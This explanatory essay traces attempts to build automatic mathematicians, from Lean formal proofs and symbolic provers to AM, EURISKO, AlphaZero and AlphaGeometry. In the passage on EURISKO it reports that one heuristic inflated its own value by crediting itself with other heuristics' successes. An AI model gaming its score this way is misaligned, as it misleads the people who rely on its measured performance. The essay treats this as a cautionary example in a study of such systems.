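# Could narrow automatic mathematicians outperform human ones, and what would that show?

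## What is an automatic mathematician, and what would count as outperforming people?

An automatic mathematician is a machine that finds and proves mathematical results without a person supplying the ideas. For decades people have asked whether such a machine could outperform human mathematicians, and whether it could do so while being narrow, with only a few design ideas behind it and no ability to write a letter or plan a journey. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved many famous open conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Most of these systems were general-purpose language models, so whether a narrow machine could outperform people is a separate question.

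Computers helped mathematicians long before any computer fitted the definition of an automatic mathematician. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, recalls how Peter Swinnerton-Dyer took punch cards to Cambridge's EDSAC II in the evenings and had it count solutions to equations such as y² = x³ + x + 37 overnight. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer studied the resulting tables and arrived at the conjecture now named after them. An automatic mathematician has to supply the idea as well, though how much human guidance the definition allows is a matter of degree. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the Riemann proof, guided the language model Claude for months. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt, according to press coverage collected by Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

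### Formal proofs and how a computer checks them

A proof in a journal is an argument for other experts, and it leaves out steps they can fill in. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that is checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs have too many steps to be practical by hand, so mathematicians use proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, and others include Isabelle and Rocq.

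A very small theorem shows what the steps look like. Tao (2026), in *Lean Grimoire*, uses it as a puzzle in a game about logic: given that A implies B, prove that A implies "A and B". If A means "it is raining" and B means "the street is wet", the claim is obvious. Formally it takes four moves:

1. Suppose A.
2. From A and the given fact that A implies B, conclude B.
3. From A and B, conclude "A and B".
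4. The supposition of A has led to "A and B", so drop the supposition and conclude that A implies "A and B".

Each move applies one rule, and a program can check it by comparing symbols, whatever A and B stand for. In Lean the proof looks like this:

```
theorem tiny (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) : A → A ∧ B := by
  intro a
  constructor
  · exact a
  · exact h a
```

The top line is the statement, with an arrow for "implies" and a wedge for "and". The command `intro a` introduces A as an assumption, `constructor` splits the goal "A and B" into two smaller goals, and the last two lines prove them. As a person types, Lean displays what remains to be proved. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates this with an even smaller theorem, 2 = 2. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal without proving it. It is useful in a draft, but anyone judging a finished proof has to check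 that no `sorry` remains.

Nobody writes research mathematics one logical rule at a time, so Lean users rely on tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps. For example, expanding (x + y)³ from the axioms of algebra takes many rearrangements, which a tactic can fill in. Lean users also build on a shared library, mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count.

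Every Lean proof must pass through a small component called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines long. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker checked the entire exported proof in under 28 minutes.

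A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since the checker would reject any proof of a false statement. A true statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more worrying. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's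 theorem matched it.

### Why listing every proof is no use

If a program can check any formal proof, a very simple program can find proofs without any mathematical talent. It writes out every string of symbols in order of length and runs the checker on each one. A proof is a finite string, so if a statement has a proof, the program reaches it after a finite number of tries.

The program is limited in principle because it runs forever if a statement has no proof, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which statements are provable. The time needed to find a proof is a far worse limit in practice. The shortest natural way of writing the tiny theorem's proof in Lean, `fun a => ⟨a, h a⟩`, has 17 characters. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁷ strings of that length, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than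 two trillion years to check them all.

Listing only legal steps shortens the list but still leaves too many sequences to check. With ten legal moves at each point, a proof of fifty steps lies among 10⁵⁰ sequences, and ten is a low estimate. Buzzard compares proving in a proof assistant to a one-player game with infinitely many moves available at every turn, including thousands of applicable lemmas. The game also has no running score, because nobody knows what it would mean for a proof to be 95% complete. Useful proof search means exploring only a tiny fraction of these sequences, and provers differ mostly in how they choose that fraction. A symbolic prover follows explicit rules of logic or algebra, while a learned prover uses a trained neural network to guide the choice.

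### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and architectural insights

A narrow system is built and trained for a single domain and has no useful ability outside it. A clear example is EQP, the program William McCune used in 1996 to settle the Robbins conjecture, a question about axioms for the algebra of logic that had been open for some sixty years. Such a program can only search for a derivation of a given formula from given axioms.

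AlphaProof is harder to classify because it only searches for proofs in Lean, but a system with many skills helped to make it. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2024, when it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. There were too few Lean proofs to train on, so DeepMind had a version of Gemini, its general language model, translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, as Adam Marblestone describes in a 2025 essay for Asterisk.

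A general-purpose model is a language model trained on text and tasks of many kinds, including mathematics. Claude is a clear example, since people use it for correspondence and programming as well as number theory. A language model trained mainly on formal mathematics is a borderline example, because it has the design of a general-purpose model but does the job of a narrow system. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, mentions one from 2020 that guided proof search and contributed proofs to the library of Metamath, another proof assistant.

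An architectural insight is a reusable idea about how to build or train a system, as opposed to more data, more computing power or knowledge that people code in by hand. Self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself or working on problems it generates, clearly qualifies, and DeepMind used the same idea for Go, chess and shogi. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has tried to write down how mathematicians find proofs and program those methods directly, which would be hand-coded knowledge even if it worked very well. Translating mathematical writing into Lean falls in between, because it produces more data, but getting reliable data that way took an idea. The researcher Christian Szegedy outlined that idea in 2020: translate a proof into code, run the checker, translate the code back into English and see whether it still matches the original.

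This last definition matters for anyone who thinks we need only a few more insights to build a narrow automatic mathematician. That claim is much stronger than the claim that enough data and computing power would produce one.

### The kinds of work mathematicians do

Proving statements is the most visible part of mathematics, but mathematicians also refute them, often by finding a counterexample. A counterexample is a proof that the statement is false, but the search for one can be quite different from other proof work because the goal is to find an object. Buzzard describes a program by Adam Wagner that refuted a 2010 conjecture about networks of points and lines. The conjecture implied that two particular measurements of any connected network with 19 points must add up to at least 1 + √18, about 5.24. Wagner's program kept altering a network to lower the sum until it fell below that figure,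 and a short calculation verified the result. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, was similarly hard to find and quick to check.

Conjecturing comes before either activity. Somebody has to propose a statement that is probably true and worth trying to prove, as Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer did. No checker can grade this work, because "worth trying to prove" has no formal definition. However, Marblestone reports a suggestion by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that an interesting conjecture compresses a lot of mathematical knowledge into a short statement.

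Building theories means inventing the concepts people use to state theorems, which can be a large job. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needed over 10,000 lines on top of mathlib just to state the problem. Mathematicians also explain why results are true, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made this work pressing. Alpöge released the proof as code with no readable paper, saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The checks established that the hypothesis is true but left mathematicians to work out why.

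### Three standards of outperformance

Whether machines outperform people depends on which part of this work we test and whom we compare them with. Contest problems are the easiest standard to apply because they have known solutions and a time limit, and thousands of people have sat the same papers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025. But contest problems are known in advance to be solvable by a clever teenager in an afternoon. Joseph Howlett argues in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* that such success is little indication of whether a computer can advance mathematics. Buzzard also points out that the solutions to old problems are on the internet, so a language model may have been trained on them.

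Open problems remove both difficulties, since there is no solution to memorize and no guarantee that one is within reach. But they introduce a selection problem, because a machine that solves forty problems in ten thousand attempts looks the same in the headlines as one that solves forty in fifty. Runge proposes a measure that would help. Let p(T | B) be the probability that the machine proves a statement T within a fixed computing budget B. The machine's "horizon" is the set of all statements for which p(T | B) is at least some chosen level, such as one half. This is a good way to track a machine over time, but Runge defines it on theorems that people have already proved and the machine has not seen, so it cannot by itself show that the machine has surpassed people.

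The most demanding standard is outperforming people at all of a mathematician's work, which includes choosing the questions, inventing the concepts and making the answers intelligible as well as proving things. A person can reasonably believe that machines have met one standard and not another. Runge, for example, writes that AI systems are now better than the best human mathematicians at proving and validating results, but supposes in the same essay that some original mathematics may remain beyond them.

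### Turing's and Gödel's versions of the question

The distinction between proving and the rest of mathematics predates the first working automatic prover. Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, describes mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgments, such as that every whole number breaks into primes in only one way. Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, and perhaps figures, so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt. The difference is clearer in a formal logic, where the rules determine which steps are valid and ingenuity is the skill of choosing the useful ones.

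Turing pointed out that if one searches through a list of everything provable, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Intuition was harder to replace, because Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable (provided that a mechanical procedure can list the axioms). No finite set of rules could therefore take over all of a mathematician's judgments. In a footnote, Turing set aside a third faculty, "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

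Current usage slightly blurs Turing's distinction between intuition and ingenuity. When a neural network picks a promising step in a formal proof, the step's validity is not in question, so in Turing's terms the choice takes ingenuity. Runge, however, treats learned provers as a sign that part of intuition can be learned. The success of these provers is little evidence about whether a machine could judge which new axioms to accept.

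In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a machine that determines whether a formula F has a proof n symbols long (Gödel 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He let φ(n) stand for the number of steps the machine needs on the worst formula, and asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine. Trying every string takes about N steps, where N is the number of strings of length n, and N grows exponentially with n. Gödel thought it entirely possible that φ(n) grows only like n or n², which would cut the work from N to the order of log N or (log N)². For the 17-character proof above, 8 × 10²⁸ tries would shrink to some fixed multiple of 17 or 289 steps. In that case, Gödel wrote, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

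Von Neumann died in 1957 without answering. The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says that one can see in it the first formulation of the P versus NP problem, which asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. That problem remains open, and the machine proofs of 2026 do not bear on it directly. Gödel's φ(n) concerns the formula that takes longest to decide. To outperform every living mathematician, a machine only has to do better on the statements that people care about. It does not have to be fast on the hardest formula, because mathematicians are not fast on it either.

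This leaves three separate questions. The first is whether machines outperform people at mathematics, which depends on the standard and the kind of work. The second is whether a narrow system could do so. The record of general-purpose models does not settle this, since their breadth may have been essential to their success or may just be a result of how companies build models. The third is what either fact would show about general ability, which Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, discussed in 2021. If a program with no other skills could outdo the best mathematicians, then skill at mathematics would be poor evidence of general intelligence, at least in a machine. If only broadly capable systems can do it, the same skill becomes better evidence, though one would still want to know whether their breadth contributed to it.

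## How far did provers built on logic and search get?

The oldest evidence on whether a narrow system could outperform mathematicians comes from symbolic provers, which don't learn from data. They answered a few questions that people had been unable to answer and turned much of plane geometry into routine calculation, but they were of little use in most of mathematics.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the memoir *Allen Newell*, and developed it with J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation. It proved theorems of propositional logic, which deals with how "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine statements. The program worked backwards from its goal. It first checked whether the goal was a special case of an axiom or an earlier theorem. If not, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies the goal" and tried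 to prove A.

One of the easiest theorems is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". In the program's system, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so the theorem means "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". Replacing p with not-p in the axiom "if p or p, then p" gives exactly this.

The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. One of its proofs was more elegant than the book's. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program's makers wrote up that proof with the program as co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic was unwilling to publish it.

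Newell and Simon gave their program rules of thumb like the ones people use. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program without them that proved all of the roughly 200 propositional theorems in *Principia* in about three minutes of computing. Wang's program uses rules that break a statement into simpler ones. It never has to guess which rule to apply next, because the order doesn't affect whether it succeeds. Propositional logic is easy, at least for statements as short as those in *Principia*, since a statement with three letters has only eight combinations of true and false to consider.

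### Resolution

Most mathematics also needs "for every" and "there is", and a variable can then stand for infinitely many things. Early programs for this language, called first-order logic, substituted one expression after another for the variables and checked whether the results contradicted each other. In 1965, Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* replaced this procedure with a single rule.

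A resolution prover assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. It writes the axioms and the negated theorem as "or" statements and combines them in pairs. For example, it infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". If the statements contain variables, the program first finds the most general substitution that makes the two copies of A match. This step, called unification, means the program doesn't have to try substitutions one at a time.

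One of Robinson's examples comes from algebra. Suppose that a multiplication satisfies three conditions:

- Associativity: (a·b)·c = a·(b·c).
- Left division: for any a and b, some x satisfies x·a = b.
- Right division: for any a and b, some y satisfies a·y = b.

The theorem is that there is a right identity, an element e with a·e = a for every a. (The number 1 plays this role in ordinary multiplication.) To refute the denial, suppose there is no such element. Then every candidate z fails for at least one element. Call that element k(z), so that k(z)·z ≠ k(z). Three resolution steps finish the job:

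1. Combine associativity with left division. If a·z = a, take any b and choose x so that x·a = b. Then b·z = (x·a)·z = x·(a·z) = x·a = b. So for all a, b and z, either a·z ≠ a or b·z = b.
2. Combine this result with the denial. Putting k(z) in place of b makes "b·z = b" false, which leaves a·z ≠ a for all a and z.
3. Combine that with right division. Putting a in place of b gives some y with a·y = a, which is a contradiction.

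The program does all of step 1 in one move. Robinson designed the rule for machines and saw no reason to keep each inference small enough for a person to grasp at a glance. In another of his examples, a single resolution step does what the older method could do only by generating more than 10²⁰⁰ special cases.

Robinson also proved that resolution is complete, meaning that if the starting statements contradict each other, some chain of resolution steps will reach the contradiction. But he warned that applying the rule to every available pair of statements is very inefficient. Suppose a program starts with 100 statements and one pair in ten combines to give something new. The 4,950 pairs yield about 500 new statements in the first round. The second round yields nearly 18,000 and the third more than 16 million, almost all of them useless. Robinson proposed ways of discarding statements that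 could never contribute to a contradiction, and much of the later work on resolution was a search for better ways to do this.

### How Wu's method turned geometry into algebra

In the late 1950s, Herbert Gelernter wrote a geometry program that proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The "Artificial Mathematician" Objection*, call the move ingenious but add that the program found it without appreciating it. The program proved only easy theorems. Harder ones usually require adding a point or line to the figure, and the possible additions are endless.

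The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün found a way to do without the figure. In *Selected Works of Wen-Tsun Wu*, Wu (2008) recalls that after two decades in topology, he worked at a computer manufacturer during the Cultural Revolution and was struck by what the machines could do. His 1977 method replaces points with coordinates and facts about the figure with polynomial equations.

*Euclid’s Algorithm vs. Euclid’s Geometry* uses a small theorem to illustrate the translation: if the line from B to the midpoint M of AC meets AC at a right angle, then AB = BC. To keep the algebra short, put M at the origin. If A is the point (a, b), then C is (−a, −b), and B can be any point (x, y). The perpendicularity condition becomes

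ax + by = 0.

The conclusion says that the squared distances from B to A and from B to C are equal:

(x − a)² + (y − b)² − (x + a)² − (y + b)² = 0.

Multiplying out the left side leaves −4(ax + by). The conclusion is therefore −4 times the hypothesis, so if either is zero, the other is too. This proves the theorem without anyone having to find a pair of congruent triangles.

Harder theorems need more bookkeeping. *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving* describes how Wu's method rearranges the hypotheses f₁, …, fₙ into a triangular form, in which each equation introduces one new unknown coordinate. The program then divides the conclusion g by these equations in turn. At each division it scales up one polynomial and subtracts a multiple of the other, so that the highest power of an unknown cancels. This continues until it arrives at an equation of the form

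c·g = q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ + r.

If the remainder r is zero, then g is zero whenever all the hypotheses hold and c is not zero. The exceptions, where c = 0, are typically degenerate figures, such as a triangle whose corners lie on one line. The program finds these exceptions by itself, though geometry textbooks often omit them.

*Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) explains that the method works because many geometric theorems remain true when the coordinates are complex numbers, which suit this kind of algebra. Alfred Tarski had already given a procedure that decides every statement of elementary geometry, but it was far too slow to prove anything interesting. Wu gave up statements about order, such as one point lying between two others, and this made his method much faster. Shang-Ching Chou's implementation proved 512 theorems, most of them in a few seconds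 each.

In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested Wu's method on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 15, while the average contestant would have solved 15.2. Four of the 30 problems could not be entered into the software. The method found 14 of its solutions within five seconds on a laptop. Adding a program that applies standard rules about angles, ratios and distances raised the total to 21, between the averages for bronze medalists (19.3) and silver medalists (22.9). The combination used no machine learning and solved four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry, in which a neural network suggests extra points to add to the diagram.

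*Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) makes the usual complaint about algebraic provers: Wu's method takes too much time and memory, and its proofs are of limited interest to human readers. The method's speed on a laptop answers the objection about time. The objection about memory still applies, since the laptop ran out of memory on the problems the method failed to solve. A page of polynomial division also doesn't tell a student why a theorem is true, though it would still be useful to a contestant who wanted only the marks.

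### The Robbins conjecture and the 200-terabyte proof

Geometry theorems from a contest already have human proofs. The Robbins conjecture did not. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed a short list of axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Writing + for "or" and n for "not", the axioms state that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter, and that

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

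It is easy to check that ordinary logic satisfies this equation, but deriving the usual laws of Boolean algebra from it, including n(n(x)) = x, was hard. EQP did so in 1996 after a search of about eight days. The program replaces equals with equals, using a form of unification that treats sums as the same if they differ only in order or grouping, so it does not spend time on rearrangements of the same expression.

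EQP's proof is short enough for people to follow. Buzzard mentions a 14-page account of it for human readers and a simplified seven-page version that appeared within a year. But Steve Winker had already reduced the problem, as mathematicians often do for one another, by showing that it would be enough to prove the existence of two elements with a certain simple property. EQP then proved that they exist.

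Other proofs are far too long to read. In 2012 a prover called Waldmeister produced a proof about algebraic structures known as loops that ran to over 30,000 lines, which Buzzard says would fill just over 1,000 pages. SAT solvers can produce even longer proofs. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and determines whether any assignment of values satisfies them all. It guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow and, if it reaches a contradiction, derives a new condition that rules out the same dead end. These derivations consist of resolution steps, in the simple case where statements don't contain "for every".

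In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this technique on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c² are all the same color. Since 3² + 4² = 5², coloring 3 and 4 red forces 5 to be blue. If 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red, because 5² + 12² = 13². Heule, Kullmann and Marek found that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot.

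There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways, or more than 10²³⁵⁵, to color 7,825 numbers with two colors. The computation split them into about a million cases and finished in two days on 800 processor cores. It could finish that quickly because each forced color rules out a vast number of colorings at once. The initial proof took up 200 terabytes, which Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning?* (2020) estimates would take more than three weeks to download over a fast connection. The same three researchers later verified a formal version in the proof assistant Coq.

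In the Quanta article, Buzzard nevertheless said that computers "have never solved a hard problem on their own". The proof of the Robbins conjecture seems to contradict this, unless "on their own" rules out help like Winker's. His claim fits the coloring problem better, because Heule, Kullmann and Marek had to reduce a question about infinitely many numbers to a finite one and choose a good way to split it up. But no person could have finished the problem from there.

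### The arithmetic of search

In each of these successes, something narrowed the search. A 50-step proof with ten options at each step has 10⁵⁰ possible paths, and a prover that tried a million paths a second would need about 3 × 10³⁶ years to go through them. If a guide eliminated most of the options, so that the effective number at each step was 1.5, there would be 1.5⁵⁰ paths, about 6 × 10⁸, and the search would take about eleven minutes. The effective number is about 1.5 when a little over half the steps leave two options and the rest leave one.

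The result is extremely sensitive to the quality of the guide:

| Effective options per step | Paths of 50 steps | Time at a million paths a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | an instant |
| 1.5 | 6 × 10⁸ | 11 minutes |
| 2 | 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 3 | 7 × 10²³ | 23 billion years |
| 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³⁶ years |

Symbolic provers succeeded where people had found a way to leave few options at each step, as in the top rows of this table. Wu's method has essentially one option at each step, because division is a calculation (although the polynomials can become too large to store). In the coloring problem, each choice forces many others. EQP had only a handful of symbols and one difficult equation, which kept the number of sensible moves small for long enough to find a proof.

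Nobody found such a guide elsewhere. A proof in number theory or topology may use any of thousands of earlier results, and a good mathematician can recognize a promising one without being able to state a rule for doing so. This may be why automated provers had, as Delarivière and Van Kerkhove wrote in 2017, progressed slowly and produced little relevant to existing mathematical questions. Faster computers could not make up for the lack of a guide, because with ten options per step, a machine a million times faster can search only six steps deeper in the same time.

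People did come to use the provers regularly as assistants. Buzzard describes a "hammer" in the proof assistant Isabelle that sends a small intermediate goal to an automated prover and tries to rebuild the answer as a checked proof. The person chooses the goals, which keeps each search short.

### AM, EURISKO and the attempt to invent concepts

Choosing good intermediate goals can greatly reduce the search for a proof. Even with only 1.5 effective options at each step, a proof of 200 steps lies among more than 10³⁵ paths. If a mathematician finds three lemmas that divide it into four stretches of 50 steps, the total falls to under 3 × 10⁹. A good definition also helps, by letting one step replace many. Provers such as EQP had no way to invent lemmas or definitions, beyond keeping formulas they happened to derive.

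In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM to invent mathematical concepts. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 heuristics for modifying them and judging which results were interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks and worked on whichever had the highest score. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors, the primes. It then conjectured that every whole number above 1 can be factored into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM proved neither conjecture, and it soon stopped proposing anything interesting.

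Lenat thought that AM had stalled because its heuristics were fixed, so he wrote EURISKO, which could modify its heuristics as well as its concepts. Its best-known success was outside mathematics, in a space-combat game, where it helped Lenat design fleets that won a national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%. EURISKO also showed how easily a program can raise a score without doing anything useful. One of its heuristics gained value by listing itself as a creator of other successful heuristics.

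In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's published descriptions of AM with what he had documented of its code and found that the two did not match well. Some important discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose pieces of program rather than on the general heuristics Lenat had described. If so, Lenat had already built some of the steps leading to the primes into the program. He also watched the runs, named concepts and could recognize a famous idea among many dull ones.

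Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a different explanation in the same year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that code. Lisp grew out of mathematical logic, and small changes to a short Lisp program often produce something with a mathematical meaning. For instance, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the lists that remain are equal. Removing the condition about the first items leaves a program that tests whether two lists have the same length, which is how AM got from lists to numbers. This method depends on a language in which small changes to code lead from one interesting idea to another. As AM's concepts became more complicated, random changes to their code mostly produced junk.

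Both criticisms weaken AM as evidence that a few general heuristics can create mathematics, though they don't make its results worthless. AM needed a great deal of help to rediscover ideas that were thousands of years old, and unlike EQP, it had no checker to determine whether it had succeeded.

### How much a few ideas can do

Wu's method is the best support for the view that a narrow system can outperform people with very little machinery. It has no general intelligence, and on many geometry problems it is faster than any person. But its main idea is a piece of mathematics about geometry, which Wu supplied, so it helps with other subjects only where their questions also reduce to polynomial equations. Resolution comes closer to a general insight about how to design a prover, because the same rule applies to any subject that can be expressed in first-order logic. Because the rule is so general,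 it gives little guidance about which steps to try, and resolution alone has never been enough for most research mathematics.

The old record may not show the limit of what symbolic programs can do. An earlier test had credited Wu's method with only 10 of the 30 Olympiad problems, but Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it. They suspected that purely traditional methods could eventually beat AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) has since reported gold-medal performance using heuristics for adding points to the figure. Symbolic provers therefore seemed weak partly because too little effort had gone into them. But these gains came in geometry, where the provers were already strong, and they again relied on people who knew the subject well.

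In other branches of mathematics, provers lacked a guide that could cut ten options to about one without a person having to discover a new method for each branch. We cannot tell from decades of symbolic provers whether a program could learn such a guide from mathematics alone or would need to know about much else.

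## Does the method that mastered chess and Go work for proofs?

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned to guide its search in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs in all three. It started with only the rules of each game and studied no human games, so it is the best model for a narrow automatic mathematician that needs only a few insights. AlphaZero's search method works well for proofs, but its self-play is harder to copy because mathematics has no opponent. The most successful provers have practiced largely on problems that people wrote.

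### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search looks ahead by running simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined before. The network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the estimate to a running average for every move on the line, from the perspective of the player who made the move.

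At each position along the way, the search follows the move with the highest score:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has rarely tried.

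Suppose that c is 1 and the search has spent 100 simulations on three moves:

| Move | Simulations (n) | Average value (Q) | Probability (P) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.270 |
| B | 25 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.115 | 0.265 |
| C | 5 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.283 |

The search tries C next because only five simulations have tried it, even though it has by far the worst average. If the new position is worth −0.05, C's score drops to 0.237 and the search returns to A. If it is worth 0.55, C's average rises to 0.05 and its score to 0.337, so the search tries C again. A fourth move with a probability of 0.001 would start with a bonus of only 0.01, and the search would probably not try it. The network's probabilities thus reduce dozens of legal moves to a few.

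### Training by self-play

The network starts with random settings, so AlphaZero's first games are terrible. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had it run 800 simulations before each training move and favor the moves that received the most. When a game ends, its result z is 1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

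(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. The first term is small when the network's value v is close to the actual result. The second is small when its probabilities p are close to π, the share of simulations that each move received. Because the search looks ahead, its preferences are usually better than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to guess those preferences, the next search starts from a better place and produces better preferences still.

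AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialized chips. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, a champion chess program whose method of judging positions came from human experts. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 games of a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Training took 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

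DeepMind used the same network design and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. But it trained a separate network for each game, so each network was still narrow, and the one trained on chess could not play Go.

### What changes when the game is mathematics

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, and AlphaZero's network covers every possible chess move with a fixed list of 4,672. A step in Lean is a line of text that can name any lemma or introduce any expression. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a proof that there are infinitely many primes, which takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. No fixed list could contain every such step, so the prover has to write its candidate steps. For this reason, most learned provers are designed as language models, even when they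 only do mathematics.

Self-play also keeps the games from becoming too easy or hopelessly hard, because AlphaZero's opponent is always exactly as good as AlphaZero. The rules of chess also supply the starting position, whereas the rules of logic do not tell a prover which statement to work on. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, call this a crucial and often neglected difference between mathematics and board games. Somebody has to supply statements of the right difficulty, and harder ones as the prover improves.

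Rewards are also much rarer in proof search than in chess. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of chess, and some of their games will end in checkmate, so a program has wins and losses to learn from at the start. A prover that picks steps at random almost never finds a proof. If it chooses among ten steps each time, it finds a particular five-step proof on average once in 100,000 attempts and a particular ten-step proof once in ten billion. Unfinished proofs earn no reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish near misses from other failures.

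The lack of an opponent helps in one respect. A prover can keep its whole search tree, abandon a line of argument after an hour and return to an earlier one without penalty, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and wait for the reply.

### AlphaGeometry and its synthetic theorems

In plane geometry, a program can generate its own problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and He, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which learned from synthetic theorems and proofs, without human solutions. AlphaGeometry relies on a deduction engine, a symbolic program that applies rules about angles, ratios and distances until it can derive nothing new.

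To make training data, the system generates a random figure and has the engine derive everything it can. It then picks one derived fact and traces the steps that led to it, which gives a theorem with a complete proof. Suppose the figure contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The engine proves that triangles ABD and ACD are congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal. That conclusion mentions only A, B and C, so the system can remove D from the statement of the theorem and treat "add the midpoint of BC" as a step in the proof. With enough examples like this, a network can learn which points are worth adding to a figure.

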